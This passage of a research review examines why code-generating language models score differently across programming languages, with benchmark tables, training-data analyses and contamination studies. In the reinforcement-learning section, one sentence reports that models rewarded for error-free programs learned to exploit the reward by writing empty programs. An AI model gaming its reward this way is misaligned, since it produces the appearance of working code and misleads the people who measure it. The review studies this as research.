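The team read about 500 of the problems and found none in which a feature of one language changed the task. Their Python results also differed from the published LiveCodeBench scores for the same models by only about 3 points on average. This is good evidence that the conversion caused no problems in Python, but the comparison doesn't cover the other eleven languages.

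The main comparison uses problems from February 2025 on, which are newer than the training cut-offs of many of the models, such as October 2024 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Pass rates were higher on older problems, which the models may have seen. The paper lists August 5, 2025 as the cut-off for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, but OpenAI released them that day, so the true cut-off is probably earlier. The paper lists no cut-off for several other models.

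The published pass@10 scores are for a set of 131 problems. The score typically varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the average of ten runs is uncertain by about one point.

### Rust is hard for some models and not for others

The table shows the average pass@1 for five of the 24 models. The two versions of Qwen3-235B differ in their post-training. The "Thinking" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly.

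| Language | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1% | 74.0% | 43.8% | 64.4% | 27.5% |
| C++ | 72.3% | 75.8% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| Java | 70.4% | 73.9% | 45.5% | 40.8% | 30.5% |
| Go | 69.9% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 11.5% | 23.9% |
| JavaScript | 70.5% | 67.0% | 26.4% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| TypeScript | 70.3% | 62.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 28.8% |
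| C# | 57.3% | 66.5% | 44.1% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Rust | 70.5% | 47.7% | 39.5% | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| Ruby | 70.2% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| PHP | 66.1% | 69.0% | 42.4% | 15.8% | 27.3% |
| Kotlin | 71.0% | 67.7% | 41.1% | 17.3% | 26.6% |
| Scala | 54.1% | 57.6% | 28.1% | 6.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B did as well in Rust as in Python. Qwen3-235B Thinking did slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B in Python, but its score dropped 26 points from Python to Rust, and the score of NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B dropped nearly 62. Rust's strict rules were the same for all three models, so the rules alone can't explain these results. Model size can't explain them either, because GPT-OSS-20B, with less than a tenth of the parameters of Qwen3-235B, scored 63.6% in Python and 61.9% in Rust.

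The two versions of Qwen3-235B suggest that post-training affects the gap between languages. The Instruct version had a gap of only 4 points between Python and Rust. The Thinking version scored 30 points higher than Instruct in Python and 33 higher in C++, but only 8 higher in Rust and in Ruby. If the cause were too little Rust in pre-training, the Instruct version should have had a wide gap too. Part of the difference may come from harder problems, which only the Thinking version can solve and which need longer programs, with more room for mistakes in Rust. But GPT-OSS-120B solved about as many problems in Python as the Thinking version and didn't have the same trouble in Rust.

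The testing software may partly explain why GPT-OSS-120B is weaker in C# and Scala. The paper's main text lists .NET 8 as the system that ran the C# programs, but its appendix lists Mono 6.12, an older alternative, along with Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. C# gained a built-in priority queue, a data structure that many contest solutions use, only in 2021, and Mono 6.12 doesn't have it. A correct program in modern C# or Scala could therefore fail to compile in this test. The old software evidently didn't hurt DeepSeek-R1-0528 much, since it scored 66.3% in Python and about 62% in both C# and Scala, but that model may use fewer new features.

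### What the Nemotron models learned from

Judging by what NVIDIA has published, the coding data behind its Nemotron reasoning models is mostly in Python and C++. Its dataset *OpenCodeReasoning-2* has about 1.4 million worked solutions in Python, 1.2 million in C++ and none in any other language. The *OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B-IOI Overview*, which describes a related model, lists 736,000 samples in Python and 356,000 in C++. NVIDIA's documentation for a smaller model, *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, includes a sample coding prompt that tells the model to use only Python.

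None of these documents lists the code used to train OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B itself. In the Hugging Face thread *Any plan to release the traing set*, a user, Shuaiqi, described the OpenReasoning training data as five million responses written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The reply named a public collection that contains the mathematics and code parts, but did not list the programming languages.

The model's scores are what one would expect from training in Python and C++. It scored highest in Python, followed by C++, then Java and C#, which share much of their syntax with C++. It scored below 20% in each of the other eight languages.

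Post-training in two languages may also have made OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B worse at the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same number of parameters but does not produce long reasoning, scored 24.7% in Rust, nearly nine times OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's score. NVIDIA trained the related model in the *Overview* from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the two models compared here probably have similar origins. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had extra training on code.

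OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B could write correct programs in these languages, but not reliably. In PHP, it solved 55.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), although only 15.8% of its programs passed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's figures were 33.6% and 27.3%, so it tended to solve the same problems every time. In Rust, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had about 37 successes in 1,310 attempts, spread over 24 problems.

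This pattern suggests that the model often had a workable method but seldom wrote it correctly in the requested language. It may have made syntax errors, or it may sometimes have ignored the request and written Python, which would count as a failure when another language was requested. The scores alone don't show which happened.

Ivanova and colleagues also classified the failures of 16 models. Wrong answers were the most common failure in almost every language, but C++, Java, Rust and Go had many more syntax and type errors than Python. The researchers conclude that models do badly in Rust and C++ because correct syntax and types are harder to produce in those languages. This is compatible with wrong answers being the most common failure if models give them at roughly the same rate in every language and compile errors add further failures.

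### A 6.3% score in JavaScript

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored between 23.9% and 30.5% in eleven of the languages, but 6.3% in JavaScript. It scored 28.8% in TypeScript, even though a model that can solve a problem in TypeScript has nearly everything it needs to solve it in JavaScript.

On all 1,055 problems in the collection, the model scored 5.7% in JavaScript and 38.7% in TypeScript, so the result is not due to luck. The test works in JavaScript, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.5% in that language. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 22.6% in JavaScript and 17.5% in TypeScript.

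One repeated mistake in the code that handles input and output would explain all this. Multi-LCB ran JavaScript on Node.js and TypeScript on Deno, and programs usually read their input differently on the two systems. If the model habitually wrote that code incorrectly for Node.js, almost every JavaScript program would fail, whatever the problem.

The effect of temperature supports this explanation. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more varied, which should hurt its results where its most likely choice is right and help where that choice is wrong. When Ivanova and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's pass@1 fell from 28.8% to 25.3% in TypeScript and rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in JavaScript. Its pass@5 in JavaScript rose from 13.4% to 26.1%.

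In the error analysis, models with 30 billion parameters or more almost never returned an empty program or one with a trivial syntax error, so Qwen2.5-Coder-32B probably did return JavaScript code. A direct test would be to replace the input-reading lines in its JavaScript programs with correct ones and rerun the programs. If this recovered most of the missing 22 points, the gap would be very weak evidence about the model's knowledge of JavaScript.

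### Changing the mix of languages in pre-training

Python's lead is hard to explain by the amount of code in each language. That amount is an obvious possible cause of language gaps, and Cassano and colleagues found that Codex generally did better in popular languages. But *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Python makes up only 3.6% of The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, compared with 17.0% for JavaScript, 8.4% for Java and 5.4% for C++. Developers choose their own mixtures, but a model trained in these proportions would get nearly five times as much JavaScript as Python.

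Ten of the collection's 619 languages account for more than 90% of its code, while Lua accounts for 0.53%, R for 0.35%, Julia for 0.10% and Fortran for 0.07%.

Existing models differ in many ways besides the mixture of languages they were trained on, so comparing them can't isolate the mixture's effect. For *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*, Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained their own models, with 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters, on code in 14 languages. For each size, they trained one model on the natural mixture of public code and four on more balanced mixtures. They treated the seven languages with the most code, including Python, Java and Go, as high-resource and the other seven, including Rust, Lua and Haskell, as low-resource.

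The Unimax balancing method divides a fixed training budget as evenly as possible among languages, but uses each language's data at most N times. Suppose three languages have 10, 30 and 200 units of code and the budget is 100 units. Shares proportional to the available code would be about 4, 13 and 83 units. With N = 1, the two smaller languages get all of their code, 10 and 30 units, and the largest gets the remaining 60. With N = 2, the shares are 20, 40 and 40, so the model trains on the smallest language's code twice.

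On a version of the HumanEval problems, the balanced mixtures changed pass@100 as follows, compared with the natural mixture:

| Model size | Low-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +112% | −15% |
| 2 billion parameters | +68% | −14% |
| 4 billion parameters | +19% | −9% |

Averaged over the three model sizes, scores rose 66% for low-resource languages and fell 13% for the others. These are relative changes, and the low-resource scores started low. With the natural mixture, programs in those languages passed an average of 5.1% of the tests for each problem, and with the N = 1 mixture they passed 9.5%. The gain also shrank quickly as the models grew, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a large benefit for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

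Repeating code added little. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 raised the share of tests passed in the low-resource languages only from 9.5% to 10.5%. Orlanski and colleagues concluded that models benefit most from code they have not seen before, which is scarce for languages with little public code.

The models trained on less Python and Java wrote programs in those languages that passed fewer tests. Unexpectedly, not many more of the programs crashed, timed out or failed to compile. Having less training code in a language apparently made the programs' logic worse but not their grammar, at least for these small models and for languages that still had plenty of code.

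### Code in one language inside the files of another

The share of a language in the training data is also hard to measure, because files in one language often contain code in another. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, ran into this problem when they trained models at Amazon on Python, Java and JavaScript, separately and all together. They sorted the files by extension and discarded any that did not fit the language's grammar. They tested the models on MBXP, their translation of the MBPP exercises from Python into more than ten languages.

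The models could solve some problems in languages that the team had never deliberately included in the training data, such as PHP, Ruby and Kotlin. Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest "spillover" as the explanation. A Python file for a website may contain JavaScript as a string, and comments in one language may quote code in another.

Spillover would also explain why the effect runs mostly in one direction. The Python-only model did well in Java and JavaScript, while the Java-only and JavaScript-only models scored close to zero in Python. Python programmers often embed other languages in their files, but Java and JavaScript programmers rarely embed Python.

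With 2.7 billion parameters or more, the models trained on all three languages beat the best single-language model in every test language. That result alone is weak support for spillover, because the multilingual models were trained on 210 billion tokens in each language, three times as much in total as the single-language models. The extra training may just have improved their general programming skill. However, their Python scores were almost the same as those of the Python-only models. If the extra 420 billion tokens of Java and JavaScript had taught general programming skill, Python scores should have risen too. Spillover would explain why they did not, because Java and JavaScript files contain hardly any Python.

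The team did not retrain without the embedded code, so spillover remains a hypothesis. If it is right, file counts understate how much JavaScript a model has seen but are fairly accurate for Python.

### Training by reward in Lua, Fortran and other languages

There is no more Fortran code to pre-train on, but post-training does not need more. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, using only programs that the models wrote themselves. This had been difficult because each language seemed to need its own problems, tests and software.

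Their method, Agnostics, has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites existing exercises as plain input and output. An exercise that asks for a Python function to identify non-prime numbers becomes a program that reads a number and prints "True" or "False". Contest problems from Codeforces need little change.
2. The researchers write a configuration file of a few lines for each language, with the commands to install the language and run a program. It can also include advice for the model, such as the right way to read input in R.
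3. The model writes 32 programs for each problem. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the successful programs more likely.

The third step depends on comparing the programs for the same problem. The training algorithm gives program i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where Rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 32 programs. If 4 of the 32 pass, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training then pushes the model strongly toward the four programs that worked and slightly away from the others.

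If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. This was a danger in Fortran, where Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, passed with only 158 of roughly 172,000 programs, or 0.09%. To raise the starting rate, the researchers showed some of the faulty programs to OpenAI's o3 and put its advice about Fortran in the training prompts. The low success rate was still enough for the model to start learning, and 6.6% of the programs passed over the whole training run.

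When the team also rewarded programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers, the models were very likely to learn to exploit the reward, for instance by writing empty programs.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each language on 5,369 Codeforces problems. They then tested each copy on 499 other contest problems, without the advice in the prompt. The table shows pass@1 for two small models before and after this training, and for a larger model that did not get it.

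| Language | Qwen 3 4B, before | Qwen 3 4B, after | Qwen 3 8B, before | Qwen 3 8B, after | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% | 22% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% | 1% |

In Fortran, the trained 4-billion-parameter model also beat Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 6%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen 3 4B on 1,987 Fortran programs written by Claude Sonnet 4, but that copy scored only 3%.

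Some of these gains may come from general practice on contest problems, which would have helped in any language. This is most plausible for Lua and Julia, where the models already had some success. On MultiPL-E, whose problems are easier and have a different format, Qwen 3 4B improved only from 61% to 64% in Lua and from 51% to 54% in Julia.

In OCaml, however, the model seems to have improved mostly at writing the language. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the mistakes in samples of programs from before and after training. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because they are easier to notice in a program that is otherwise sound.

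Two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve with this method, possibly because the problems were too hard for them to succeed often enough. Pass rates of 7% to 25% are still low. But the rise from 0% to 15% in Fortran, without any new human-written Fortran code, shows that the pre-trained model could do more in the language than its first score suggested.

### Cangjie, a language from 2024

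Fortran and Lua are decades old, and every large model's training data includes some of both. Cangjie, a statically typed language from Huawei, is a better test of how models handle an unfamiliar language because it first appeared on June 21, 2024, according to *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026). Programmers use it to write applications for Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, built a set of 248 Cangjie tasks called CangjieBench. They translated all 164 HumanEval problems by hand, along with 84 tasks from ClassEval, a Python benchmark in which the model writes a whole class, a group of related functions that share data. Six models, each with more than 200 billion parameters or of undisclosed size, attempted the tasks under several conditions:

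- In direct generation, the model received only the task.
- With syntax rules, the prompt also contained a summary of Cangjie's grammar, 2,146 tokens long.
- With retrieval, a search program added three passages to the prompt, either from the official documentation or from a collection of public Cangjie code.
- As an agent, the model could read the documentation and run the compiler as it worked.

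The table gives pass@1 over all 248 tasks, with one program per task.

| Model | Direct | Syntax rules | Retrieved documentation | Retrieved code | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 50.4% | 26.2% | 33.9% | 66.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.3% | 40.7% | 23.8% | 23.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 39.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2.8% | 33.9% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 19.0% or 21.4% |
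| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0% | 30.2% | 20.2% | 10.9% | not tested |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 2.0% | 24.6% | 8.5% | 10.5% | not tested |

(Qwen3-Coder-480B has two agent scores because the team ran it in two different agent programs.)

When the models were given only the task, their programs almost always failed before any test could run. About 84% of the failed programs contained grammar from another language, such as a Python "if" without parentheses around its condition. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the algorithms and only lack the means to write them in Cangjie.

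The effect of the syntax rules is better evidence for this than the compile errors, because a program that never runs reveals little about whether its method was right. The summary contains no algorithms, yet it raised GPT-5's pass rate on the HumanEval part from 6.7% to 64.0%. With the same summary and ten attempts per task, GPT-5 solved 96.3% of that part at least once. It must have been able to find a method for nearly all of those problems, so its 6.7% pass rate reflected trouble with the language. The HumanEval problems are easy and had been public since 2021, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar or difficult ones.

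Retrieval helped less than the summary in every case. A few passages about a function don't help much if the model can't write a loop in the language. With retrieval, more than half of the failures came from using grammar from other languages, compared with 30% with the summary. Once the models had the grammar, their most common mistake was calling library functions that Cangjie doesn't have.

About 9% of the failures with the summary occurred instead because the model added its own main function, the starting point of a program, which clashed with the one in the test. Like Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probable trouble with JavaScript input, this is a problem with the format of the test.

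The agent results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 scored 16.5 points higher as an agent than with the syntax rules alone, while Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse as agents than with a single prompt that contained the rules. Agents also use many more tokens. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-5 used about 392,000 tokens per task as an agent and solved 84.8%. Ten separate attempts with the syntax rules used about 46,000 and solved 96.3%, but that score is pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

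Cheng and colleagues also gave the models a correct Python solution to translate. For GPT-5 with the syntax rules, the pass rate on the HumanEval part then fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, and the share of programs that compiled fell from 67.1% to 45.1%. The model apparently copied Python habits that the Cangjie compiler rejects. As an agent, GPT-5 could run the compiler and fix such errors, and the Python solution raised its pass rate over all the tasks from 66.9% to 77.0%.

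## Near-copies of solutions in the training data

Zheng and colleagues' second conjecture was that a model may solve a problem in Python and fail it in Go because its training data contained a similar program in Python only. For this to produce a language gap, near-copies must be more common in one language than in the other, and a copy must help the model more in the language it is written in than in others. Researchers have good measurements of how much copies help in Python, but much weaker evidence on how copies are spread across languages.

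### How to find a near-copy

People who copy code often change it a little. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) uses three standard grades of copy. A type 1 copy differs only in layout and comments. A type 2 copy may also have different names, types and fixed values. A type 3 copy also has whole statements added, deleted or changed.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for such copies with two measures. The first is edit similarity, which depends on how many characters someone would have to change to turn one program into the other. Take the central line of Euclid's method, written with two sets of names:

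```python
a, b = b, a % b
x, y = y, x % y
```

Each line has 15 characters, and five of them differ, so the similarity is

100 × (1 − 5/15) ≈ 67

Riddell and colleagues found that programs with a score of about 70 usually had little in common, so this measure would miss the copy.

The second measure compares structure using Dolos, a program that detects plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos converts each program into a tree of its parts, such as an assignment with a remainder on its right-hand side. It ignores names and counts the short sequences of parts that the two trees share. The two lines above have the same tree, so they score 100.

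Riddell and colleagues found a pair that shows the same difference in real code. The reference solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different by testing `len(data) == len(set(data))`, and returns True or False. The training data contained a function about graphs that tests `len(graph) == len(set(graph))` and returns 1.0 or 0.0. The pair scored 79 on edit similarity and 93 on structural similarity. Another solution appeared in the training data almost unchanged, but with most of its lines commented out. It scored 91 on edit similarity and 0 on structural similarity, because comments are not part of the syntax tree.

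Riddell and colleagues therefore used the higher of the two scores. They compared each solution with every stretch of the same length in the training files, then ran the slower structural comparison on the 500 closest matches.

A program can get a perfect similarity score without being a near-copy of the solution. A function that finds the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, matched one that doubles a number, `b << 1`. The search also flagged the HumanEval problem about sorting the values at every third position of a list, but the match it lists only checks whether a number's digits are in order.

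The search can also miss real copies. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, points out that one task can have several correct solutions with little code in common. For example, a search for Euclid's method would miss a program that finds the greatest common divisor by trying every number in turn.

### Seen and unseen problems in Python

Riddell and colleagues searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for the solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems and 500 MBPP problems. They counted a problem as seen if its solution had a match with a score of 100.

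| Training data | HumanEval problems seen | MBPP problems seen |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (code from GitHub) | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| The Stack (Python files) | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The Stack's creators had already tried to remove both tests from its training set by matching text. The greatest common divisor was one of the problems with ten or more matches in the Pile.

StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on the Stack, did far better on the problems it had seen. On MBPP, its pass rate was 71.2% for the 104 seen problems and 33.8% for the rest. On HumanEval, its pass rate was 64.5% for the 31 seen problems and 22.6% for the rest.

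Riddell and colleagues checked whether the seen problems were simply easier, as they might be because people write short, common functions more often. They used CodeGen-NL, a Salesforce model trained on the Pile, which had matches for only two of the 104 seen MBPP problems. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of those 104 problems and 19.6% of all 500, so they were harder than average for a model that had seen almost none of them. This is good evidence that the copies helped StarCoderBase on MBPP. The check doesn't work on HumanEval, because the Pile had matches for 16 of the same 31 problems.

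A model can still fail a problem when its training data contains a near-copy of the solution. StarCoderBase failed 29% of the seen MBPP problems. One of them asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) + …. The training data had at least ten matches for the solution, but the model wrote a program that adds up all the numbers below n.

Removing the seen problems lowered every model's score but did not change the ranking. StarCoderBase still scored highest, followed by CodeGen-NL and then Pythia, another model trained on the Pile. On MBPP, StarCoderBase led Pythia by 23.8 points with all the problems included, and by 13.9 points after Riddell and colleagues removed every problem with a match above 80. The second figure is less reliable because they removed different problems for each model.

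These results suggest roughly how large a language gap near-copies could produce. StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on all the MBPP problems and 33.8% on the unseen ones, so the seen problems raised its score by 7.8 points. On HumanEval they raised it by 7.9 points. If a model had near-copies in Python and none in Go, and the seen problems were otherwise of average difficulty, copying alone would produce a gap of about 8 points between the two languages. The gap between Python and Go in the CodeGeeX study was 8.5 points.

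That is only a possibility, because Riddell and colleagues searched only the Python code in the Stack and tested the models only in Python. They note that the Stack may contain similar programs in Java. Their study shows that copies matter, but explaining a gap between languages would also require a count of the copies in the other language.

### How much a copy helps in another language

A model that has seen a solution in one language may also do better in others, which would narrow the gap the copy creates between languages. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this by training CodeLlama, an open code model from Meta, on HumanEval solutions rewritten in a different style of Python, in C, and in a mixture of C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then tested the models in Python.

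| Model | No extra training | Solutions in Python, reworded | Solutions in C | Solutions in five other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% | 48.2% | 67.1% |

Solutions in C raised the smaller model's pass@1 in Python by 12.8 points, while solutions in Python raised it by 34.8 points. For the larger model, the gains were 12.2 and 45.1 points. Solutions in C therefore helped roughly a third as much as solutions in Python. If the same ratio holds from Python to Go, the 8-point gap above would be closer to 5 or 6 points.

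The comparison is inexact because Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained the models on the test solutions at the end of training, which is much more concentrated exposure than a few copies among billions of lines of code. They also did not train a comparison group on unrelated C programs, so some of the gain may come from practice on short functions. The conjecture concerns the reverse direction, from Python to a language with less code, where the benefit could be smaller.

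It may also matter whether the solution appears next to a description of the problem. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, took test items from the public training data of StarCoder and LLaMA and changed some of the words and code to make comparison items the models had not seen. The models scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the original items than on the changed ones when the training data contained the solution together with its description, but no higher when it contained the solution without the description.

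StarCoder scored higher on paired items in both Java (27.9 against 25.4) and Python (5.8 against 4.7). A copy therefore seems to help in either language, so copies would favor Python only if Python had more of them.

The scores measure how closely a program's text resembles the reference solution, not whether the program works. With five runs per group, several of the differences were only just significant. The finding about unpaired solutions also seems to conflict with the large effect in the StarCoderBase results. Code on GitHub usually has a descriptive function name or a comment, so many of the solutions that Riddell and colleagues found may have come with a description, which could explain the conflict.

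### Counting copies in each language

The largest count by language is Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*. They compared 83 software tests with the training data of StarCoder, which included 12 million Python files, 20 million Java files and 14 million C and C++ files. They cut each test item and each training file into pairs of neighboring tokens and calculated

similarity = (pairs found in both) / (pairs found in either)

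If two programs each have ten distinct pairs and share eight, their similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. Zhou and colleagues flagged every match with a similarity above 0.7, using a fast approximation to avoid calculating the similarity for all 1.7 trillion combinations. Eight programmers then reviewed the flagged matches and found that 28% were real copies.

On average, 4.8% of the items in a Python test were in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These figures seem to support the conjecture, but they come from mostly different tests (36 for Python, 27 for Java, and 20 for C and C++). Two of the tests also distort the averages. All of QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty Python programs, was in the training data because someone had uploaded a copy to GitHub. For BigCloneBench, a set of Java code, the figure was 55.7%.

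The table shows the averages with and without these two tests, and the tests that exist in more than one language.

| Test | Python | Java | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, average | 4.8% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Average without QuixBugs and BigCloneBench | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| HumanEval (Python) and HumanEval-X (Java, C++) | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeEditorBench, finding bugs | 10.7% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
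| CodeEditorBench, adapting code to a new requirement | 7.2% | 9.9% | 8.3% |

Even the 2.0% average for Python is probably too high. Zhou and colleagues report that 10.8% of the problems in APPS, a collection of Python exercises, are copied, but their count of 108 out of 10,000 is 1.1%. Correcting this lowers the average to about 1.8%.

Results on CodeEditorBench, a set of code-editing tasks, show no consistent ranking of languages. Many of its problems come from LeetCode, and people post LeetCode solutions in whatever language they use. The problems also differ between languages, so the scores are not directly comparable.

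Only the HumanEval row shows more copied problems in Python than in the other languages, with three out of 164 against none. But the training files date from 2015 to 2022, and Zheng and colleagues released the Java and C++ versions only in September 2022, so copies of those versions had little time to appear in them.

Zhou and colleagues found matches for 1.8% of HumanEval, while Riddell and colleagues found matches for 18.9% in much the same Python files. The difference arose mainly because Zhou and colleagues compared each item with a whole file. If a solution has 40 different token pairs and the file has 400, the similarity is at most 0.1, even if the file contains an exact copy. Riddell and colleagues compared each solution with every stretch of the file, so they could find such a copy, but their looser matching also produced false alarms.

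Zhou and colleagues also compared pass rates on copied and uncopied APPS problems. On the first attempt, StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the copied problems and 0.9% of the others, so its pass rate was 4.9 times as high on the copied ones. But there were at most 108 copied problems, of which it solved at most five, so this ratio is very uncertain.

*CIDR* (2026) describes a more recent search in several languages. Before training a model on a collection of industrial source code, the researchers removed every file that shared 13 tokens in a row with a solution to a HumanEval or MBPP problem. They searched for the Python solutions and for versions in PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. They removed 907 of the 404,720 files, and 850 of those 907 matched versions in languages other than Python.

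This doesn't mean that Python had fewer copies, because the count depends on how many files the collection has in each language. A single PHP task, splitting a list into parts, also accounted for 380 of the files. Most matches were short, common pieces of code rather than copied solutions. A useful comparison would count the matches per problem in each language and check whether they were copied solutions.

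### Problems published after the training cut-off

If near-copies cause the language gap, the gap should shrink on problems published after a model's training cut-off, because the model had no solutions to copy in any language. It should also disappear on older problems that have no near-copy in the training data in either language. If the cause is a language's strict rules or too little training in it, the gap should remain in both cases.

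Ivanova and colleagues compared pass rates by the month each problem was released. For the ten best models, scores averaged over the twelve languages were higher on older problems and dropped around the models' cut-off dates. They took this as evidence of contamination, and state in their summary that contamination differs between languages.

An average over twelve languages can't show differences between them, but the appendix charts each language separately. Scores fell in every chart, from about 80% to about 60% for the best models. The appendix attributes the decline to contamination and harder contest problems, which affect all the languages. The monthly charts therefore do not support the claim about differences between languages.

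The paper's tables allow a more direct test. They give pass rates for all 1,055 problems, for those released from July 2024 on, and for those released from February 2025 on. Both models below have an October 2024 cut-off, so only the last row consists entirely of problems released after it. The first two rows also include those problems.

| Problems | Qwen3-235B Thinking: Python | Rust | Gap | Qwen3-32B: Python | Rust | Gap |
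|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2023 to May 2025 | 85.6% | 58.8% | 26.8 | 77.5% | 51.4% | 26.1 |
| July 2024 to May 2025 | 76.7% | 50.9% | 25.8 | 63.4% | 41.4% | 22.0 |
| February to May 2025 | 74.0% | 47.7% | 26.3 | 57.6% | 40.1% | 17.5 |

The gap stayed the same for Qwen3-235B Thinking and shrank by a third for Qwen3-32B. The smaller model's result may support the conjecture, but harder problems could also shrink the gap. Suppose a model writes a known method correctly 90% of the time in Python and 60% of the time in Rust. If it finds a method for 80% of the problems, the gap is 24 points. If it finds one for only 60% of a harder set, the gap is 18 points, even though it writes known methods in each language as reliably as before.

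Under this explanation, the scores in both languages fall by the same proportion, whereas near-copies that exist mostly in Python would make the Python score fall proportionally more. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 26% in Python and 22% in Rust. If its Python score had also fallen by 22%, it would have been about 60.5% on the newest problems instead of 57.6%. Near-copies in Python could therefore explain about 3 of the original 26 points.

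Qwen3-235B Thinking's score fell by 14% in Python and 19% in Rust, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Other languages show no clear pattern either. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 26% in Scala, a less popular language, and 15% in Kotlin.

Near-copies can't explain the 26-point gap that Qwen3-235B Thinking still had on the newest problems, because its training data ended before those problems appeared. Near-copies are also an unlikely cause of the Elixir gap in Svetkin's LeetCode test, which used recent problems.

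A weaker version of the conjecture is still possible. A new contest problem often combines familiar techniques, and the training data may contain code for a technique in Python and C++ but not in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that similar problems or solution templates may have affected their results even after they filtered by date. But seeing many standard routines in a language is much the same as getting more training in it, so this version is hard to distinguish from the explanation that the model had more training in some languages than in others.

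### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test the conjecture by searching a model's training data, but only if that data is public, which rules out the leading commercial models. For a model whose data is public, such as StarCoder, they would need a set of problems with several reference solutions in each language. They would search the files in each language separately, compare the solutions with parts of files, and check the matches by hand. They could then sort the problems by whether the training data had a copy of a solution in Python only, Go only, both, or neither.

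If copies cause the gap, the model should do better in Python on the first group and better in Go on the second, with no gap on the other two. If a gap remains on problems with no copies, something else must cause at least that part of it.

Such a study would still have the problem that Riddell and colleagues faced, that common problems are both easier and more often copied. Researchers could avoid this by planting the copies themselves:

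1. Write new problems that no one has published, with solutions and tests in Python and Go.
2. Assign each problem at random to one of the four groups.
3. Add the assigned solutions to the training data, together with the problem descriptions, and train a model on it.
4. Generate many programs for each problem in both languages, and compare the gap between the groups.

Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small models from scratch with test items added to the training data, but they did not compare the same problem in two languages. Orlanski and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to study mixtures of languages, so an experiment that makes this comparison is feasible at that size.

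The number of problems depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Phi-4's chance of solving the same Codeforces problem typically differed by about 33 points between Python and C++. If the differences between Python and Go vary as much, comparing two groups of 100 problems gives a standard error of

33 × √(2/100) ≈ 4.7 points

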